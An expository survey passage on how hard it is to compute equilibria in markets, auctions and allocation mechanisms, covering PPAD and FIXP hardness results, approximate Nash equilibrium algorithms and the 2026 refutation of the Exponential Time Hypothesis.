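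Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed that, among all ways to divide the goods, such an equilibrium maximizes the sum, over all buyers, of the budget times the logarithm of the utility. The price of a good is the rate at which this sum would grow if there were slightly more of the good. In the example, a little more of good 1 would raise buyer 1's utility, now 10, at a rate of 10 per unit. The logarithm of her utility would grow at a rate of 10/10 = 1, and multiplying by her budget gives the price of $10. If buyer 2 got the extra amount instead, the sum would grow at a rate of only 3. The maximization problem is convex, so an allocation that no small change can improve is the best overall, and algorithms can find it in polynomial time.

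Buyers may still misreport their utilities. Suppose buyer 1 claims to value the goods at 5 and 15. The equilibrium prices become $5 and $15, and she gets all of good 1 and a third of good 2. By her real values this is worth 11, while buyer 2's utility falls from 10 to 6.67. Adsul and colleagues think buyers are very unlikely to report truthfully. They also found a Nash equilibrium of the reporting game that gives every buyer the same utility as honest reporting. In it, every buyer reports the true equilibrium prices as her utilities, here 10 and 10, and ties between buyers are broken the right way.

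### Fisher markets with diminishing returns

The Eisenberg–Gale method also works for many other utilities, provided that doubling a buyer's bundle doubles her utility, as it does for buyers who want goods in fixed proportions. It fails if a second unit of a good is worth less than the first. The simplest utilities with this property are separable piecewise-linear concave (SPLC), where the value per unit of each good falls in steps and the utility of a bundle is the sum of the utilities of its goods.

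Chen and Teng (2009), in *Spending is not Easier than Trading*, proved that finding an equilibrium of an SPLC Fisher market is PPAD-complete. Vazirani and Yannakakis proved this independently. Chen and Teng's basic gadget has one buyer, who has $3, and two goods, with one unit of each for sale. Good A is always worth 2 per unit to her. Good B is worth 4 per unit up to one unit and 1 per unit after that.

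At $1.50 each, the first unit of B gives the buyer the most value for her money. She buys it and spends the rest on A, so both goods sell out. They also sell out at any other prices from $1 to $2 that add up to $3. If every unit of B were worth 4 to her, the market would clear only at $1 for A and $2 for B. With diminishing returns, the price of B can be anywhere from $1 to $2, and subtracting 1 gives a number between 0 and 1. A market with many such pairs of goods can represent the mixed strategies of a two-player game, with one pair for each probability.

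Buyers with tiny budgets then impose the conditions for a Nash equilibrium, with one buyer for each ordered pair (i, j) of a player's strategies. Each buyer first buys goods whose total cost rises with the advantage of i over j, then spends what is left on the pair of goods that represents the probability of j. If i is better than j, she runs short of money and buys too little of one good in that pair. That good's price falls to the bottom of its range, which sets the probability of j to zero.

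Chen and Teng's proof required the market to clear almost exactly. In *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets*, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) showed that the problem is PPAD-complete even if supply and demand for each good may differ by any fixed fraction below 1/11. They reported that their follow-up paper, *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026), raises this limit to 1/9. So unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to clear these markets to within 11% of supply.

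If buyers want goods in fixed proportions, a Fisher equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, but the problem becomes PPAD-hard if traders bring goods to exchange instead of money. Finding an equilibrium can also be hard when utilities are linear, if the market allocates chores that agents do for pay. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (2026) shows that this problem is among the hardest in the intersection of PPAD and PLS.

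### Assigning places without money

An equilibrium of Shapley and Shubik's housing market is easy to compute because linear programming finds both the best assignment and the prices. But a university that assigns dormitory rooms may not want to favour students who can pay more. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed giving every agent one unit of artificial money to spend on probability shares of the places. Each agent must buy shares that add up to exactly one and chooses the affordable combination with the highest expected utility. At equilibrium prices, the shares that agents buy of each place also add up to one. A lottery then gives each agent a single place with the probabilities she bought.

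Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme*, repeat an example from the original proposal:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 100 | 80 | 0 |

All three agents rank the places in the same order, so a fair rule that uses only rankings gives everyone a one-third chance of each place, for expected utilities of 36.7, 36.7 and 60. At prices of 2, 1 and 0, agent 3 buys place 2, and the others each buy half of place 1 and half of place 3. Expected utilities rise to 50, 50 and 80. Nobody envies anyone else, because all have the same budget and could have bought the same shares. If agents always choose the cheapest of their best options, no other allocation makes someone better off without making someone else worse off.

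Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that an equilibrium always exists. The rules differ from those of a linear Fisher market only in that every agent must buy exactly one unit, but this changes how demand reacts to prices. Suppose an agent with a budget of 1 values a popular place at 1 and an ordinary one at 1/2, and the popular one costs 2. If the ordinary place is free, she buys half of each. If it costs 0.5, she can afford only a third of the popular place, because the rest of her unit now costs money too. Raising the price of one place thus lowers her demand for the other, which never happens in a linear Fisher market.

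Hardness proofs use agents like this one to make one price affect another. Chen and colleagues start from a threshold game, in which each vertex of a directed graph has a number between 0 and 1. A vertex must have the value 0 if the values on its incoming edges add up to clearly more than 1/2, and 1 if they add up to clearly less. The market has a price for each vertex. If the price at one vertex is high, the agents who represent its outgoing edges buy less at the next vertex, whose price then falls, as the threshold game requires. The same agents also react to the price at the vertex they buy from, so the proof has to cancel the unwanted side effects.

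They conclude that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete if the permitted error is 1/n^c for n agents and any constant c above zero. With an error of ε, an agent may overspend by ε and get up to ε less utility than the best she can afford, where utility ranges from 0 to 1. Finding an equilibrium with high welfare is harder still, because it is NP-hard to tell whether the highest welfare in any equilibrium is at least w or only slightly more than 175/176 of w.

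Chen and colleagues' hardness proof uses agents with up to four different utility values. Vazirani and Yannakakis had already found a polynomial-time algorithm for two values. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, settled the case of three by showing that the problem is PPAD-complete even if every agent rates every place 0, a or 1, where a is any fixed fraction. The problem is therefore easy when students rate rooms only as good or bad, but hard when they can also rate them as acceptable.

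In *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (June 2026), Braverman, Liu and colleagues asked whether the problem stays hard when the allowed error does not shrink as the market grows. This is difficult to prove because an agent with a 5% tolerance can waste about 5% of her budget on places she doesn't want. Together, the agents could remove a few percent of all places from the market and so disable some of the reduction's gadgets. The reduction therefore had to start from a problem that stays hard even if a small fraction of its constraints fail. Braverman and colleagues assumed the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which is that PPAD contains such a problem. They needed no conjecture if agents never pay for places that are worthless to them.

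OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026. As Liu, Tao and Yan (2026) point out in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*, this implies that computing an approximate Hylland–Zeckhauser equilibrium is PPAD-hard at some constant error. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm with error at most slightly more than 0.0755, so the problem becomes easy at a tolerance no higher than that.

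Exact equilibria may have irrational prices. Liu and colleagues proved that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete, even if only the allocation is needed. FIXP is the class of problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from ordinary arithmetic, maxima and minima. If the function cannot multiply variables together or divide by them, the class shrinks to PPAD. Finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is also FIXP-complete, so assigning rooms exactly by this scheme is as hard as solving any such game.

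### Course seats and nearly equal budgets

Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes gives all students the same artificial budget and lets each buy her favourite affordable schedule of courses. Because seats are indivisible, such an equilibrium may not exist. If two students want the only seat in a course, both can afford it at any price up to their budget, and neither can at a higher price. If their budgets are instead 1 and 1.05, a price of 1.03 lets only the student with the larger budget afford the seat.

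Eric Budish generalized this idea in a mechanism that some business schools use. It lets budgets differ by up to β and allows a small total mismatch, called the clearing error, between the numbers of seats sold and available. He proved that for every β above zero, an equilibrium exists with a clearing error of at most α*, a bound that depends on the instance. Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some constant β.

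The proof builds on a reduction by Abraham Othman, Christos Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, which encodes arithmetic in course prices by using students who want particular pairs of courses. Suppose 100 students want only statistics and law together, law has 50 seats, and budgets range from 1 to 1.05. If statistics costs 0.3, law must cost between 0.7 and 0.75. If law cost less, all 100 students could afford the pair, which is too many for its 50 seats, and if it cost more, none could and the seats would stay empty. The price of law is thus 1 minus the price of statistics, with an error of at most β, which is 0.05 here.

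Other groups of students perform other operations, and together they form a circuit with loops, whose values must all be consistent. Earlier proofs that finding such values is hard applied only when the errors shrink as the circuit grows. Rubinstein showed that finding them is still PPAD-complete with a constant error at every gate, so allowing a little more inequality between students does not necessarily make the allocation problem easier.

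### Auctions in which bidders must guess

In a second-price auction for a single item, the winner pays the highest competing bid, and bidding one's real value is always a best strategy. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so each bidder has to guess what the others will bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and expects a single rival to bid any amount between 0 and 10 with equal probability. A bid of b wins with probability b/10 and gains her 10 − b if it wins, so her best bid is 5. Against two such rivals, she wins with probability (b/10)², and her best bid is about 6.67. The rivals' bids also depend on what they expect her to bid.

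The equilibrium is a bidding function for each bidder that gives her best bid for every value she might have, given her beliefs about the others' values. Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, reports that Aris Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that computing an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete and computing an exact one is FIXP-complete. In their model, the bidders' beliefs are private and may differ. This helps the proof because a bidder who is sure that all but two rivals don't want the item reacts only to those two. The probability of beating both is a product, which supplies the multiplication that FIXP requires. Later proofs cover bidders who share the same beliefs, but one requires the tie-breaking rule to be part of the instance, and another requires the bidders' values to be correlated.

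Second-price auctions also become difficult if several run at the same time and a bidder doesn't want all the goods. Suppose a firm needs one van, worth $2,000 to it, and has no use for a second. Four vans, A to D, are for sale in separate auctions. A rival bids $1,000 on two of the vans and far more than they are worth on the others. The cheap pair is equally likely to be A and B, B and C, or C and D. If the firm bids $1,500 on B and D only, it wins exactly one van in every case and gains $1,000. If it bids on B and C instead, it pays for two vans when those are the cheap pair.

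With many vans and many cases, the firm must choose a set that contains exactly one cheap van in each case. This is Exact Cover in another form, so finding even a single bidder's best reply is NP-hard. Bidding is difficult because the goods are substitutes and the bidder can't make one bid depend on the result of another. Yang Cai and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2014 that finding an equilibrium of simultaneous second-price auctions with uncertain values is PP-hard. The class PP contains NP and includes questions such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

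### Advertisers with budgets

Online advertisers take part in huge numbers of auctions and usually leave the bidding to software. In pacing, a common method, the software sets an advertiser's bids by multiplying her value for each item by the same number between 0 and 1, called her multiplier. In a pacing equilibrium, no advertiser exceeds her budget, and any advertiser with money left over has a multiplier of 1. Advertisers who tie for an item may share it.

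A small example shows how second-price auctions complicate this. Ava values advertising slot 1 at 10 and slot 2 at 6. Bo values slot 1 at 6 and slot 2 at 10. Each has a budget of 5. There are three equilibria:

| Ava's multiplier | Bo's multiplier | Ava gets and pays | Bo gets and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 5/6 | Slot 1 for 5 | Slot 2 for 5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 5/6 of slot 1 for 5 | 1/6 of slot 1 for 1, slot 2 for 3.6 |
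| 1 | 0.6 | Slot 1 for 3.6, 1/6 of slot 2 for 1 | 5/6 of slot 2 for 5 |

In the middle row, Bo's high bids drain Ava's budget. She has to bid less, which makes slot 2 cheap for Bo and leaves him enough money to keep bidding high. An advertiser's spending therefore depends on her rivals' multipliers, which in turn depend on hers.

Shimizu reports that Xi Chen, Christian Kroer and Rachitesh Kumar proved that finding any pacing equilibrium of second-price auctions, even an approximate one, is PPAD-complete, and that later work extended this result to constant approximation errors. Finding the equilibrium with the highest revenue or welfare is NP-hard.

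If winners pay their own bids instead, an equilibrium is easy to compute. Ava and Bo then both have a multiplier of 0.5, each wins the slot they prefer for 5, and there is no other equilibrium. First-price pacing always has unique multipliers, and an Eisenberg–Gale program computes them in polynomial time. But a designer who switches from second-price to first-price auctions to make pacing predictable gives up the guarantee that an advertiser without a budget limit can simply bid her value.

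Some advertisers set a target cost per action instead of a budget. The software gets as many actions, such as purchases, as it can while keeping the average cost within the target. Suppose the target is $10, and two items each bring one purchase, at prices of $4 and $15. The average is $9.50, so the advertiser buys both, although one costs more than her target. If a rival's bid raises the first price to $6, she can buy only 80% of the second item. A rival's bid for one item can therefore change how much she gets of another.

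Aggarwal, Perlroth and Zhao (2023), in *Multi-Channel Auction Design in the Autobidding World*, study such advertisers, and others with budgets, when several channels such as search and video each run second-price auctions with minimum prices. An equilibrium always exists once the channels have set these prices, but finding one is PPAD-hard. This makes it harder for a channel to predict the revenue from a new minimum price, because it would need to know how all the bidders will adjust.

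Shimizu proved in November 2026 that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete in three models:

- advertisers who may not pay more in total than the value they receive, which is equivalent to a target cost per action, if their multipliers have a fixed upper limit above 1
- sellers with budgets who compete for ranked advertising positions and may own several products
- throttling, in which an advertiser with a budget keeps her bids fixed but takes part in the auctions only with a certain probability.

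FIXP-hardness is difficult to prove for second-price rules because finding the second-highest bid involves only comparisons, while the proof requires exact multiplication or something as powerful. Shimizu shows that the function 1/(1 + τx), for any fixed positive fraction τ, is enough when combined with addition and subtraction. Reciprocals can produce squares, for example, because 1/x − 1/(x + 1) equals 1/(x² + x). Budgeted pacing isn't on the list because it always has an equilibrium with rational multipliers, so even the exact problem is in PPAD.

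### A fairer rule for a food bank

Equilibria can also be hard to compute in mechanisms without payments. A food bank has to give away donations as they arrive, before it knows what will come next. Aleksandrov and Walsh, in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Online Fair Division*, compare two rules for doing so. Under LIKE, each item goes at random to one of the charities that ask for it. Under BALANCED LIKE, the draw includes only those with the fewest items so far, which prevents one charity from getting everything by luck.

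Suppose two items arrive in turn. Charity 1 values them at 1 and 2, and charity 2 values them at 2 and 1. If both charities ask for both items, each expects a value of 1.5 under either LIKE or BALANCED LIKE. Under BALANCED LIKE, charity 1 can do better by not asking for the first item. Charity 2 then gets the first item and charity 1 is sure to get the second, so each receives a value of 2. Under LIKE, not asking for the first item would leave charity 1 with a 50% chance of getting the second, for an expected value of 1.

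Under LIKE, a single charity never gains by misreporting, so honest requests are always an equilibrium. If groups of charities coordinate their requests, a polynomial-time algorithm still finds an equilibrium. For BALANCED LIKE, Aleksandrov and Walsh state that finding a pure equilibrium is NP-hard even if every item is worth 0 or 1 to each charity. They reduce from the problem of finding a small set of edges in a graph that share no vertices and to which no further edge can be added. In the reduction, one charity has a positive chance of getting the last item exactly if such a set exists. The problem is hard because who may receive an item depends on all the earlier random draws, which can have exponentially many outcomes.

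However, Aleksandrov and Walsh also show that honest requests are an equilibrium in every instance the reduction constructs. An algorithm that always returned honest requests would therefore find an equilibrium in all of them. The reduction shows that it is hard to tell whether the honest equilibrium is the only one, but not that it is hard to find an equilibrium.

### The mechanisms compared

"Constant error" in the table means that the problem is hard for some fixed tolerance, however large the market.

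| Mechanism | Does an equilibrium exist? | Complexity of finding one | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, one-to-one | Always | Polynomial | Doctors only move down their lists and hospitals only trade up |
| Fisher market, linear utilities | Always, if someone wants each good | Polynomial | The equilibrium solves a convex problem |
| Fisher market, SPLC utilities | Yes, if every buyer always wants more of some good | PPAD-complete, also at constant error | Diminishing returns leave prices free to represent variables |
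| Hylland–Zeckhauser | Always | Exact: FIXP-complete; PPAD-hard at constant error | Each agent must buy exactly one unit |
| Nearly equal incomes, course seats | Yes, with a small clearing error | PPAD-complete at a constant budget inequality | Students want indivisible combinations |
| First-price auction, private beliefs | Yes, in the model studied | Exact: FIXP-complete; approximate: PPAD-complete | The best bid depends on the rivals' bidding functions |
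| Simultaneous second-price auctions, uncertain values | Yes, if bids and values are finite and bidders may randomize | PP-hard | Separate bids can't express that goods are substitutes |
| Budget pacing, second-price | Always | PPAD-complete, also at constant error | Rivals' bids determine an advertiser's spending |
| Budget pacing, first-price | Always, with unique multipliers | Polynomial | The equilibrium solves a convex problem |
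| Target cost per action, second-price | Always | PPAD-hard; exact: FIXP-complete with capped multipliers | The price of one item affects what an advertiser can pay for others |
| Throttling, second-price | Always | Exact: FIXP-complete; PPAD-complete at constant error | Spending depends on which rivals take part |
| LIKE | Always (honest requests) | Polynomial | Each item is a separate lottery |
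| BALANCED LIKE | Yes, in the instances used for the proof | Hard to tell whether honesty is the only equilibrium | Eligibility depends on all earlier draws |

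## Are approximate equilibria easier to find, and how long must the search take?

For several mechanisms in the previous section, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when a constant error is allowed, but those proofs use markets and auctions with many goods or agents. Allowing error helps more in games with only two players and N strategies each. The algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an approximate equilibrium of such a game in quasi-polynomial time, because a small random sample of strategies from an equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium itself.

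### Why small samples are enough

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let x and y be the mixed strategies of players 1 and 2 in an exact Nash equilibrium. Draw k strategies at random from y, and let y′ be the mixed strategy that plays each draw with probability 1/k.

Against y′, each of player 1's strategies earns the average of k independent draws, whose expected value is the strategy's payoff against y. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, this average is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−kε²/2). We can sample player 1's mixture in the same way to get x′. Each player has N strategies, so the probability that at least one of the 2N averages is off by more than ε/2 is at most 4N·exp(−kε²/2). This is below 1 once k exceeds 2 ln(4N)/ε², so some pair of samples must keep all 2N averages within ε/2 of their expected values.

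Such a pair is an ε-approximate equilibrium. The mixture x′ contains only strategies from x, all of which earn player 1 the maximum payoff v in the exact equilibrium. Against y′, each of them earns at least v − ε/2 and no other strategy earns more than v + ε/2, so player 1 gains at most ε by switching. The same holds for player 2. Each player's payoff also stays within ε/2 of the exact equilibrium payoff. If x and y form the equilibrium with the highest welfare, the welfare of x′ and y′ is therefore at most ε lower.

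An algorithm cannot draw these samples without x and y, but it can try every possible sample. There are N^k lists of k strategies for each player, so it checks at most N^(2k) pairs. Since k is about (log N)/ε², this takes N^(O(log N/ε²)) steps.

With ε = 0.1, k is 1,659 for 1,000 strategies and 3,041 for a million, so a thousandfold increase in strategies less than doubles the sample. But the search is too slow to use for games of ordinary size. With 1,000 strategies there are more than 10^1,500 pairs of samples, even ignoring the order of the draws. Trying every pair of sets of strategies and solving for the probabilities would be faster, at about 10^602 attempts. Sampling is faster only in much larger games, where both methods are impractical. The algorithm matters because its running time grows much more slowly than an exponential.

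### How close polynomial time comes

A tolerance of 1/2 is easy to achieve. Player 1 starts with any strategy a, and player 2 picks a best reply b. Player 1 then finds a best reply c to b, and plays a and c with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 loses nothing when playing c and at most 1 when playing a, so player 1's average loss is at most 1/2. Player 2 always plays b, which loses nothing against a and at most 1 against c, so player 2's average loss is also at most 1/2.

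For example, the two street vendors choose between the north and the south of a town. If vendor 1 starts in the north, vendor 2's best reply is the south, and vendor 1's best reply to that is also the south. So vendor 2 goes south, and vendor 1 tosses a coin to choose between north and south. Vendor 1 earns 1.5 on average and could earn 2 by always going south. Vendor 2 earns 0.5 on average and could earn 1 by going north. Each vendor could therefore gain 0.5, which is 1/6 of the largest payoff, 3.

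Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, list the later records. After 1/2 came 0.382, 0.364 and 0.3393. The last of these, by Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis, stood for fifteen years until Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Evangelos Markakis reached 1/3. Li and Li's own algorithm, from October 2026, guarantees about 0.3095. (The recent guarantees all allow an extra error δ, which can be as small as we like if we accept a longer running time.)

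The last three algorithms all start from some profile and adjust both players' mixtures to reduce the larger of the two players' gains from deviating, until no small adjustment helps. The resulting profile may still be far from an equilibrium, so a second phase mixes its strategies with others that the first phase produced. On some games, each of the two older algorithms does as badly as its guarantee permits, so a sharper analysis could not have improved the guarantees. Li and Li added new ways to mix the strategies in the second phase. They used OpenAI's Codex, which proposed the algorithm and developed the proof.

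Their proof covers games of every size by replacing each payoff that appears in the argument with an unknown number, keeping the inequalities these numbers must satisfy, and finding the largest possible gain. The number of unknowns depends on the algorithm's steps, not on N.

An approximate equilibrium can still include bad strategies. In a well-supported equilibrium, every strategy a player uses must have a payoff within ε of the best. According to *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026), the best polynomial-time guarantee for this stricter notion is 1/2. For games in which the players have interchangeable roles, the paper's algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with an error below 1/3 in which both players use the same mixed strategy.

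Guarantees get worse with more players. The best known guarantee for three players is 1/2. A general method turns a guarantee of α for some number of players into a guarantee of 1/(2 − α) for one more player, which gives 2/3 for four players, 3/4 for five and 8/9 for ten. A guarantee of 1 would be worthless, because no player can gain more than 1.

An error of 0.3095 is still large. If a firm's profits in an auction range from nothing to $10 million, it might gain about $3 million by changing its bid, so it would be unlikely to keep the bid it has. The designer needs to know whether polynomial-time algorithms can reach much smaller errors.

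### Why P ≠ NP is not enough

If finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game were PPAD-hard for some constant ε, the sampling algorithm would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time. Rubinstein (2017), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, considers this unlikely and concludes that a quasi-polynomial lower bound is the most one can hope to prove. For the same reason, finding equilibria with near-best welfare is unlikely to be NP-hard.

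The assumption that P differs from NP is too weak to prove such a bound. It rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability, but not one that takes n^(log n) steps. Theorists therefore start from hypotheses about specific running times.

| Hypothesis | Problem | Claim | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | 3-SAT with n variables | For some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps | False |
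| Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) | Satisfiability of a formula of length n | No algorithm takes 2^(n^0.99) steps, and the same holds for any other fixed power below 1 | Open |
| PPAD-ETH | End-of-Line with programs of total length n | Every algorithm needs 2^n steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent | Open |

### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation of it, and Anthropic followed with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. Both algorithms take 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps and count the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether any exist.

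*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's version turns the counting problem into one enormous sum. The sum uses K tables, and every two tables share a string of bits. Each setting of all the strings selects one entry from every table. These entries are multiplied together, and the sum adds up the products for all settings. With S shared bits in total, calculating this directly takes about 2^S steps. The algorithm instead rewrites the requirement that tables agree on their shared bits as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs. It then merges groups of tables within each term and repeats the process on the merged tables.

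Each round squares K, the number of tables the method can handle, and divides the exponent by about √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the rounds together reduce the exponent by a factor of about √log K, which is the source of the square root in the running time. This saving grows slowly, since doubling √log n requires raising n to the fourth power.

The new algorithms therefore change nothing at practical sizes. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, even after his improvements, would overtake the best older ones only at about 2^420 clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, he puts the crossover at about 2^8,600,000,000 variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries all assignments on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables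 and clauses.

NP-hardness results for allocation games are also unaffected, since they don't depend on ETH. The speed-up doesn't apply to all other NP-complete problems. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT takes too many variables. If a problem with 100 yes-or-no choices becomes a formula with 10,000 variables, trying all 2^100 combinations is much faster than solving the formula.

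### Good equilibria and the Satisfiability Hypothesis

The refutation does affect proofs that used ETH to derive a running time, such as the one by Braverman, Ko and Weinstein in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* (2014). They proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding approximate equilibria with near-best welfare would give an algorithm for satisfiability that takes about 2^√n steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

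Their proof uses a technique called birthday repetition. It starts with a PCP theorem, which turns any formula into a slightly longer one that either is satisfiable or has at least a fixed fraction of its clauses violated by every assignment. Suppose the new formula has 10,000 variables and 10,000 clauses. A referee asks one player about 100 random clauses and the other about 100 random variables, and each player answers with truth values. The 100 clauses mention 300 variables, counting repeats, and each has a 1% chance of being among the other player's 100. The two sets of answers therefore overlap in three places on average, much as two people in a modest crowd often share a birthday, and the referee can use the overlap to catch inconsistent answers.

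In the equilibrium problem, a strategy is a question and an answer, and both players earn more if their answers fit. A side game punishes a player who neglects some of the questions, so the players also do the referee's job of choosing questions. For a formula of size s, each question covers about √s clauses or variables, so the number of strategies N is about 2^√s, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. If satisfiability takes 2^s steps, finding an approximate equilibrium takes about N^(log N) steps, which matches the running time of the sampling algorithm.

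*Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) used a different side game to extend the bound to every tolerance below 1/8. In this game, a player can gain 1 by deviating unless the other player chooses questions almost evenly. The payoffs run from −4 to 4, so rescaling them to between 0 and 1 turns a tolerance just under 1 into one just under 1/8. The paper also proved, under ETH, that it takes quasi-polynomial time to decide whether a game has an approximate equilibrium that avoids certain strategies, or two that differ clearly.

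Because ETH is false, these lower bounds need a different assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. The new algorithms are consistent with SH, since √log n grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The paper also proves that SH is equivalent to the corresponding claim about 3-SAT in terms of the number of variables. The proof splits a formula with many clauses into formulas with few clauses, keeping their number and length small enough that an algorithm with a power saving on the short formulas would also give one on the original.

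They give a general rule for transferring lower bounds from ETH to SH. Equilibria are not among their examples, but the rule applies to them too. A formula of size s gives a game with log N about √s. An algorithm that found near-best approximate equilibria in N^((log N)^0.9) = 2^((log N)^1.9) steps would therefore decide satisfiability in about 2^(s^0.95) steps, which contradicts SH. Constructing the game takes time polynomial in N, or about 2^√s up to logarithmic factors, which is small by comparison. The same calculation works for any fixed power below 1 in place of 0.9.

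The bounds of Braverman and colleagues and of Deligkas and colleagues thus still hold in slightly weaker form. SH cannot rule out smaller speedups, such as dividing the exponent log N by log log N, but it still rules out polynomial time. Braverman and colleagues proved, without assuming ETH, that a polynomial-time algorithm for good equilibria would solve satisfiability in about 2^√n steps, which would be a far greater advance than the one of October 2026. The evidence from planted clique also suggests that the problem is hard, and it does not use SH.

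SH could also be false. Majdoddin gives some reason to think that the new methods will not refute it. He proves that any algorithm that merges tables in the same grid pattern as Anthropic's can reduce the exponent by at most a factor of log K, while refuting SH would require a fixed power. His proof does not cover methods that work differently.

### Any equilibrium and PPAD-ETH

A designer who accepts any approximate equilibrium needs a separate lower bound, because SH concerns a problem that may have no solution. Rubinstein proved that, if PPAD-ETH is true, then for some constant ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game takes N^((log N)^(1−o(1))) steps. Apart from the vanishing term in the exponent, this matches the running time of the sampling algorithm. With 1,000 strategies, N^(log₂ N) is about 10^30, but the theorem describes only how running time grows, not how long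 a game of a particular size takes.

Rubinstein's constant is extremely small. Deligkas and colleagues say it is orders of magnitude below their own tolerance of about 1/8. For two players, nobody knows whether an approximate equilibrium can be found in polynomial time for any error between Rubinstein's constant and 0.3095.

PPAD-ETH narrowly survived the refutation of ETH. We can write the search for an end of a line as a 3-SAT formula whose size is proportional to that of the "next" and "previous" programs. The new 3-SAT algorithms therefore also speed up End-of-Line slightly, and a hypothesis that End-of-Line requires a full 2^(cn) steps would now be false. But as *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, PPAD-ETH has always allowed for logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the new algorithms save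 no more than that.

The same translation shows that PPAD-ETH is the stronger of the two open hypotheses. If SH were false, End-of-Line would have an algorithm with a fixed power saving in the exponent, so PPAD-ETH would also be false. The cryptographic evidence that PPAD is hard mostly supports the weaker claim that End-of-Line has no polynomial-time algorithm.

PPAD had no PCP theorem, so Rubinstein could not use birthday repetition and instead gave a long proof that uses error-correcting codes. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture from the previous section, proposed by Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, would provide such a theorem if true. Under the conjecture, it is PPAD-hard to assign values to a circuit with loops so that all but a small fraction of its gates work approximately correctly. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* shows that several versions of the conjecture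 are equivalent, including one in which every value is the input to exactly one gate.

Panageas and colleagues note that the original conjecture also requires a quasilinear reduction, meaning that an End-of-Line instance of length n becomes a circuit of size n times some logarithmic factors. The circuit's size affects the lower bound on running time. If the circuit had n² gates, birthday repetition would turn it into a game with log N about n, and a lower bound of 2^n steps would be only about N, which does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm. With about n gates, log N is about √n, and 2^n becomes N^(log N). OpenAI's proof of September 2026 gives a quasilinear reduction, so birthday repetition now works for PPAD too.

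### Smaller errors

The sampling algorithm becomes much slower as the tolerance ε shrinks. Its sample size grows like 1/ε², so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the sample size by 100. The exponent in older lower bounds grew only like (log N)/ε, so those bounds did not rule out a much faster algorithm for small ε.

*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) closed most of this gap. It proved that when the error ε shrinks slowly towards zero as the game grows, but stays well above 1/√N, no algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium within N^(((log N)/ε²)^(1−c)) steps for any fixed c above zero. The proof assumes PPAD-ETH and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI has proved the conjecture, so the result now depends only on PPAD-ETH.

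The older bound comes from ordinary birthday repetition. The source problem has m variables on each side and a few constraints on each variable. If each player's question covers k variables, two questions share about k²/m constraints. The payoffs shrink in the same proportion, so the error can be at most about k²/m. Setting this equal to ε gives k = √(εm). Since log N is about k, m is about (log N)²/ε. If the source problem takes 2^m steps, the bound is therefore N^((log N)/ε).

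Golowich gives the players blocks of different sizes. Player 1 has t large blocks of h variables, and player 2 has h small blocks of t variables, where t·h is about m. He arranges the blocks so that each large one shares only a constant number of constraints with each small one. A large block would normally need 2^h possible answers, but he uses only about 2^t. Player 1 can still express any combination of values by mixing these answers, but on a scale that is smaller by a factor of about t/√m. The tolerable error is now about t/√m instead of t²/m. Setting it equal to ε gives t = ε√m, so m is about (log N)²/ε² and the bound becomes N^((log N)/ε²).

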